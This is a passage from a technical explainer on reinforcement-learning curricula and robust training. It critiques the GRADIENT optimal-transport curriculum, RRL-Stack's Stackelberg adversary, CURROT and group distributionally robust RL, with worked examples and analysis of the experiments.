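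Many target distributions don't resemble a bell curve. A single bell curve that covers two narrow gaps at opposite ends of a wall, or the half-circle of goals in the box-pushing task, also covers many tasks outside the target. Optimal transport needs only samples from the target, so the target can have any shape.

### How far apart are two tasks?

Cells in a corridor have an obvious distance, but a wide gap on the left of a wall and a narrow one on the right do not. Huang and colleagues start from *bisimulation*, which treats two states as alike if they pay the same rewards and lead to states that are themselves alike. For a given policy, the distance between states $s$ and $s'$ is

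$$d(s,s') = |R(s) - R(s')| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(s),P(s')\big)$$

where $R(s)$ is the expected reward for the next step and $P(s)$ is the distribution of the state that follows. Because $d$ appears on both sides, the computer starts with every distance at zero and reapplies the formula until the numbers settle. The distance between two contexts is the average distance between their starting states.

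Ordinary bisimulation instead takes the largest difference over all actions, including those that no sensible agent would choose. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, called this "pessimism", and Huang and colleagues use the same term. It describes the distance and doesn't imply that the trained agent is cautious. In Castro's example, two states are worth the same to an agent that acts well, but the best action is *a* in one and *b* in the other. Comparing *a* with *a* and *b* with *b* makes the distance between the states equal to their full value. Measuring the distance under a single policy avoids this.

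The policy-based distance also has a problem: it can misjudge which cells are close when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent in the corridor always heads for the goal and γ is 0.9. If every move costs 1, cell 1 is 1.71 from cell 3 and 5.13 from cell 9, which is a sensible order. If the agent instead earns 1 on arrival and nothing before, the distances are 1.81 to cell 3 and 1.43 to cell 9, so cell 9 counts as closer. This happens because the formula counts rewards that arrive at different times as differences, adds them up, and discounts the later ones. The error matters because rare rewards are the main reason for wanting a curriculum.

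If we add a second corridor that mirrors the first, matching cells have a distance of zero under the best policy. But an agent that has learned only to go left in one corridor doesn't know to go right in the other. The distance compares the rewards for doing tasks well and doesn't measure what the agent must learn to do them.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their distance is generally hard to compute exactly and suggest simpler substitutes. One is *Euclidean distance*, the straight-line distance between two contexts, which suits open spaces but ignores walls. Klink and colleagues ran GRADIENT in a maze where the goal moved around a long wall. The agent's average return on the target tasks was 0.60 when the distance was the shortest walkable path, but 0.01 when it was Euclidean.

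Another substitute is the *difference in expected return*. Two goals equally far away in opposite directions give equal returns, so this measure puts them at distance zero. In the same maze it gave 0.55, but Klink and colleagues calculated it from the optimal policy, which a designer does not have before training. Huang and colleagues estimated it from the current policy in a U-shaped maze. At first the estimates were so poor that the planned route went through the obstacle. A larger first step might have landed in the obstacle, but the early steps stayed near the source, and the route improved as the agent learned.

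The remaining option is a *learned embedding*. One neural network maps contexts into a new space where straight-line distances approximate the chosen task distance, and another maps points in that space back to contexts. Transport takes place in the new space. The result can be no better than the distance being approximated. If two unlike tasks have a distance of zero, the first network should map them to the same point, and the second cannot recover both tasks from it. As printed, this version also restarts from the latest distribution after each stage while β keeps growing. If β grew by 0.25 per stage in the corridor, the starts would be unevenly spaced, at 1, 3, 6, 8.25 and 9.

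### What the transfer theorem covers

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how much return the agent loses when it enters a new stage. Let $\rho_k$ be the task distribution at stage $k$, $\pi_k^*$ the best policy for that stage, and $V$ the expected return. Then

$$V^{\pi_{k+1}^*}(\rho_{k+1}) - V^{\pi_k^*}(\rho_{k+1}) \le m\,W(\rho_k,\rho_{k+1})$$

The left side is the best return possible in the new stage minus the old policy's return there. On the right, $m$ is a constant that depends on the problem, and $W$ uses the bisimulation distance under an optimal policy.

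With distance measured in cells, four steps along the corridor give a bound of $2m$ for each new stage, and eight steps give a bound of $m$. Smaller steps make each transition gentler, but the bounds still add up to $8m$, and the agent has to pass the threshold more often.

The bound does not explain why transport should beat mixing, because it uses unsquared distances, and by that measure the two move equally far. In a quarter-step, mixing moves a quarter of the starts eight cells, while transport moves all of them two cells. Under the same assumptions, the mixture therefore gets the same guarantee, even though the agent has to handle starts at cell 9 from the first step. The average loss is small only because few episodes start there. The theorem limits how much return the agent loses, but it does not address how hard that return is to recover.

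The theorem also assumes that the context sets only the starting state, while movement and rewards work identically in every task. This holds for the maze but not for the point mass, where the gap determines which movements are possible, or the pushing task, where the goal determines the reward. Huang and colleagues call this a main limitation. In the appendix, they also assume that transitions are deterministic and that, from an unfamiliar start, each random move takes the agent exactly one unit closer to the previous stage's starts or one unit farther away.

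These assumptions conflict. The appendix puts every reward between 0 and 1 − γ, so two states can differ by at most 1 − γ at each step, and their distance can be at most

$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = 1$$

But the appendix also requires every non-zero distance to be at least 1. Every distance must then be exactly 0 or 1, so an agent at distance 1 cannot move a unit farther away, as the proof requires. Allowing larger rewards would remove this conflict, but the proof also relies on returns never exceeding 1, so its constants would have to change too. Huang and colleagues say they chose the extra assumptions to keep the proof concise, and a repaired version may well exist. As published, the theorem gives a reason to expect smooth transfer but does not guarantee it.

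### What a curriculum does about excessive caution

GRADIENT addresses the kind of over-conservatism in which an agent learns nothing because training is too hard. If starts at cell 9 are solvable but almost never lead to a reward, starting first from cells 3, 5 and 7 in turn gives the agent something to learn at each stage.

A curriculum does not directly correct agents' tendency to give up too much ordinary performance for protection. At β = 1, GRADIENT maximises the average return over the target distribution, as ordinary training on the target would. The curriculum affects whether training succeeds but does not change what counts as a good policy. Of the bold and careful policies compared earlier, GRADIENT would favour the bold one unless the worst conditions made up more than six-sevenths of the target. It avoids excessive caution in that comparison only because it does not optimise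 for the worst case.

The result therefore depends heavily on the target, which the designer has to choose. A driving agent that starts on dry roads with an all-ice target finishes training on ice, and nothing in the algorithm preserves its skill on dry roads. If the target includes impossible tasks, the curriculum still moves toward them, whereas the adversary in RRL-Stack has an incentive to avoid them.

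## Testing the trained agents

To find out whether an agent is robust without being too cautious, an experimenter has to measure its return in ordinary conditions and as conditions get worse. The experimenter also has to repeat the training, because runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce very different agents.

A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of that spread. If returns follow a bell curve, then with five runs per method, as in the RRL-Stack experiments, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With three runs, as in the GRADIENT experiments, it is 0.5 to 6.3 times. Testing each agent for more episodes doesn't narrow this range much, because the number of trained agents stays the same.

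### RRL-Stack on the highway

In the highway test, the protagonist had to merge from a ramp without hitting another car or the end of the ramp. At every step, the adversary set the other car's aggressiveness, which determined how hard it accelerated. The other car could drive only in the middle lane, while the protagonist could change lanes.

Huang and colleagues compared RRL-Stack, using Stack-PG and an α of 0.5, with ordinary training and with a zero-sum game. The zero-sum game used the *maximin operator*, which updates the adversary three times for each protagonist update. They tested each agent for 48 episodes, with the other car's aggressiveness ranging from 0 to 10.

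The researchers also measured returns during training with no adversary on the road. After about 20 rounds, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane, and the protagonist's return fell to the lowest possible level and stayed there. Ordinary training was fast and stable, but the other car never hit the agent during training, and the agent coped badly when that car's aggressiveness changed. The RRL-Stack agent learned to enter the middle lane and then move straight to the far left lane, out of the other car's way. Its average return was much higher than either alternative's and varied much less.

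The agent merges at once instead of waiting for an empty road, so it isn't driving timidly. But the comparison with the zero-sum agent changes both the game and the algorithm, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the adversary's new reward or from Stack-PG. The zero-sum agent was also easy to beat because it had learned nothing useful. An agent trained against a zero-sum adversary with limited powers would have been harder to beat.

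PAIRED would have been an even harder baseline to beat. Huang and colleagues call it the closest relative of their method but did not test against it. Its adversary is also trained to maximize regret, so a comparison would have helped to show what the Stackelberg part adds. The test also varied the same quantity that the adversary had controlled in training, so it gives no evidence about other changes, such as a slippery road or a second car.

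### Landing with delayed controls

The second test used a simulated lunar lander, which at each step fires its left, right or main engine, or none. The adversary delayed these commands by 0 to 10 steps and could change the delay at every step. In testing, the delay stayed the same throughout an episode.

Huang and colleagues show results only for delays of 0 to 4, because every method did badly beyond that. RRL-Stack with Stack-PG scored higher than the baselines, particularly at delays of 0 to 3. A delay of 0 is the ordinary condition, so in this test the agent became more robust without doing worse than the other methods in normal use.

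The missing delays affect how to read this result because six of the adversary's eleven options were delays that no method handled well, and a zero-sum adversary has a strong incentive to choose them. The task therefore suits RRL-Stack. It would be useful to see how a zero-sum agent performs with the delay limited to four steps.

Unlike the highway test, the lander experiments separate the game from the algorithm. In one comparison, Huang and colleagues kept Stack-PG and changed α:

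| α | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not robust |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | Highly robust |
| 0.6 and 1 | Over-conservative |
| Tuned automatically | About as good as 0.4 and 0.5 |

The change between 0.5 and 0.6 is consistent with the formula for the adversary's objective, though 0.6 might work in a task that scores failure differently. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the over-conservative agents flew too carefully or had learned little.

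In the other comparison, they kept α at 0.5 and changed the algorithm. Stack-PG trained more steadily than either the maximin operator or alternating ordinary gradient steps, and its results varied less. This is the best evidence for Stack-PG, because the adversary had the same goal throughout. But with only five runs per method, the difference in spread would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if one standard deviation were at least about three times the other. The version with ordinary gradient steps is the closest to PAIRED in these experiments, although PAIRED estimates regret differently.

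### What the GRADIENT tests measured

For GRADIENT, Huang and colleagues measured how quickly an agent reached a satisfactory return on the target tasks and how high its return eventually rose. They evaluated the agents on 30 episodes over three random seeds, with these settings:

| Task | What the context sets | Step size for β | Return threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | One of 51 starting positions | 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 | −15 |
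| Point mass | Position and width of the gap | 0.1 | 40 |
| Box pushing | Target position of the box | 0.2 | −25 |

In the maze, agents that trained only on the target tasks learned nothing. GRADIENT learned much faster than the alternatives at all three step sizes, though the smaller steps slowed it slightly. Choosing starting positions at random worked better than gradually mixing the target into the source. This fits the corridor example, because random starts at least include the middle of the route.

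The maze result depends on unusually good information, because Huang and colleagues calculated the distances between starting positions with a pathfinding algorithm that finds the best route through the maze. An engineer who already knew that route would have little need to train an agent to find it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a designer won't always have the best policy, and they present the maze as a toy example of what a suitable distance can do.

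The main comparison in the point-mass test was with SPDL, a self-paced method that moves a bell curve of tasks towards the target as the agent improves. The test suited SPDL because the source and target were both bell curves. SPDL and GRADIENT learned at roughly similar speeds and reached the same final return. Both did much better than methods that choose tasks by the agent's progress or by task difficulty, without regard to the target. Those methods seldom make the agent practise on one narrow gap in one particular place. Huang and colleagues also report that their rewards ran from about 0 to 100, while those in the earlier SPDL experiments ran from 0 to 10. They could not find the cause, but the training curves had a similar shape.

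In the box-pushing test, Huang and colleagues had to fit SPDL's bell curve to the half-circle of targets, so many of SPDL's tasks were far from the real ones. GRADIENT learned faster and finished with a higher return. They chose this task to show the value of handling targets of any shape. The test does show that, but it gives little evidence about which method is better when a bell curve fits.

All three tests used the same physics as training and the same target distribution that the agents had practised in the final stage. The results therefore support GRADIENT as a way to learn hard tasks, but its robustness to changed conditions remains untested.

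### A rival curriculum

Klink and colleagues compared GRADIENT with their own method, CURROT, which also uses optimal transport but applies the return threshold to every task separately instead of to the average. It works roughly as follows:

1. Record the tasks on which the agent has recently passed or failed the threshold.
2. Use those results to predict the agent's return on nearby tasks.
3. Move each training task as close to the target as possible, up to a maximum step, while its predicted return stays above the threshold.
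4. If a task's predicted return is too low, go back to one on which the agent has succeeded.

Klink and colleagues wrote their own version of GRADIENT and tried three step sizes and several thresholds. They had a stake in the outcome, but in most tests they trained 20 agents per method, far more than the original experiments did.

When every task was feasible, the two methods did about equally well. In one test, with 81,920 possible tasks, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. All 20 runs of each method produced a good agent, while training directly on the target succeeded in only some runs. In a point-mass test with narrow target gaps on both sides of the wall, both methods learned to get through either gap. An earlier self-paced method, limited to a single bell curve, learned to get through only one.

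GRADIENT performed better than CURROT with a poor measure of distance. In the maze with a long wall, the two methods scored about the same when the distance was the shortest walkable path. When the distance was the difference in the best policy's return, GRADIENT scored 0.55 and CURROT scored 0. CURROT reached 0.45 after Klink and colleagues made it keep its tasks more varied.

### How impossible tasks stall the curriculum

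The methods differed most when the target included impossible tasks. In a goal-reaching test by Klink and colleagues, the context set the goal's position and how close the agent had to get to it. The allowed distance ranged from 18 units down to 0.05, and every target task used 0.05. Goals could lie anywhere in a square 18 units wide, but the agent could reach only part of a square 14 units wide, so at least 38 per cent of the target tasks, by area, were impossible.

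A goal behind a wall is no problem while the agent only has to get within several units of it. As the allowed distance shrinks, more of these goals become unreachable, and GRADIENT's fixed path has no way around them. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. If a fraction $q$ of the tasks is impossible, the agent can pass a threshold $\delta$ only if its average return on the remaining tasks is at least

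$$\frac{\delta}{1-q}$$

Klink and colleagues set GRADIENT's threshold at 0.6 in this test. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the agent would need to average 0.75 on the rest. If two-fifths were impossible, it would need a perfect score on the rest, and with any more than that, no agent could pass. Discounting makes the threshold even harder to reach, because a success that takes many steps is worth less than 1. An agent could therefore master almost every feasible task and still get stuck just below the threshold.

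GRADIENT learned more slowly than CURROT here and performed much worse by the end. Only an agent that trained exclusively on reachable goals did better than CURROT. Adding *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up, improved GRADIENT but not CURROT.

Klink and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker to cross a track with obstacles, using 32 runs per method. In one version most of the obstacles were too high to cross, and in the other most tasks were trivial. CURROT had the best average in both. GRADIENT beat random practice when most tasks were impossible. It did slightly worse than random practice when most were trivial, but the difference was not significant. The source and target both covered the whole range of tasks evenly, so GRADIENT had no real path to follow between them. Klink and colleagues had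 to add a search for solvable tasks to both CURROT and GRADIENT.

Training can also stall at the first stage. In one experiment, Klink and colleagues described each gap with up to 30 numbers: ten possible positions, ten left widths and ten right widths. The simulator used the smallest width on each side. A random gap is 4.25 units wide on average with one value for each width, but about 1.2 with ten. In the versions with many numbers, neither method reached the threshold on the source tasks, so neither curriculum moved beyond them. Both methods worked once the source tasks included easier gaps.

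Klink and colleagues propose combining CURROT's ability to adapt with GRADIENT's simplicity. A designer might, for instance, keep GRADIENT's path but drop tasks the agent seems unable to learn. That would require predicting the agent's return on individual tasks, which GRADIENT currently avoids, and a wrong prediction could remove a task the agent was about to learn.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built on CURROT and used it as their strongest baseline, but did not test GRADIENT. Their method trains several models to predict what will happen in a task and gives priority to tasks on which the models' predictions differ. On the point mass with two target gaps, it averaged 6.17 over ten runs, compared with 5.6 for CURROT. On the walker with mostly impossible obstacles, which was tested with only three runs, it peaked earlier and higher than CURROT,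 at about 131, but finished at 102, compared with 124 for CURROT.

These rankings may not carry over to other tasks. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers work on such curricula, focuses on methods because performance comparisons often depend heavily on the environment and experimental settings.

### Guarding against a mistaken belief

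Later in 2022, Zhao's group took another approach to excessive pessimism. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that doesn't know which task it faces and has to work it out while acting. Its example is a robust self-driving car that treats every human driver as aggressive, whatever the driver has just done. The car waits until the road is clear and holds up the traffic behind it.

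Their method sorts similar tasks into groups. The agent starts by considering every group equally likely and updates its belief with Bayes' rule as it observes more. Because that belief may be wrong, training prepares the agent for the worst belief within a set distance of it. Leaving out the updates over time, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat b\in\mathcal{C}_b}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat b}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mu_z}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

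Here $b$ is the agent's belief, $\mathcal{C}_b$ is the set of beliefs close to it, $z$ is a group, $\mu_z$ is the mix of tasks in that group, and $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ on task $m$.

An invented example shows why the groups matter. Suppose waiting always earns 11, while merging earns 20 if the other driver is calm, 0 if pushy and −40 if reckless. The agent believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the driver is calm and a 5 per cent chance each that the driver is pushy or reckless. The designer allows for 10 percentage points of error in these probabilities.

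| How the agent judges merging | Value of merging | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the belief | 16 | Merge |
| Assume the worst driver | −40 | Wait |
| Shift 10 points from calm to reckless | 10 | Wait |
| Shift 10 points from calm to a group that is half pushy, half reckless | 12 | Merge |

With groups, only half of the error falls on the reckless driver, so the agent can merge while still allowing for some error. After seeing the driver act aggressively, it would shift its belief and wait. Xu and colleagues find that grouping limits the worst outcome in this way and leads to less conservative policies for the same amount of error.

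The agent's extra boldness depends on knowing the mix of drivers in each group. If all the aggressive drivers in a new city were reckless, merging would be worth only 8 in the last row, and the agent should wait. Another simplification makes the agent more cautious. Xu and colleagues let the worst belief vary independently at each step to make the problem solvable, which is probably harsher than a real mistake that stays the same from step to step.

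Zhao and his colleagues train the agent on stored experience in which they deliberately distort its beliefs. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, simulated robots and a football game. In these tests, its agents coped better with mistaken beliefs than agents from classic robust training. However, the objective offers no protection against a task that belongs to none of the groups.
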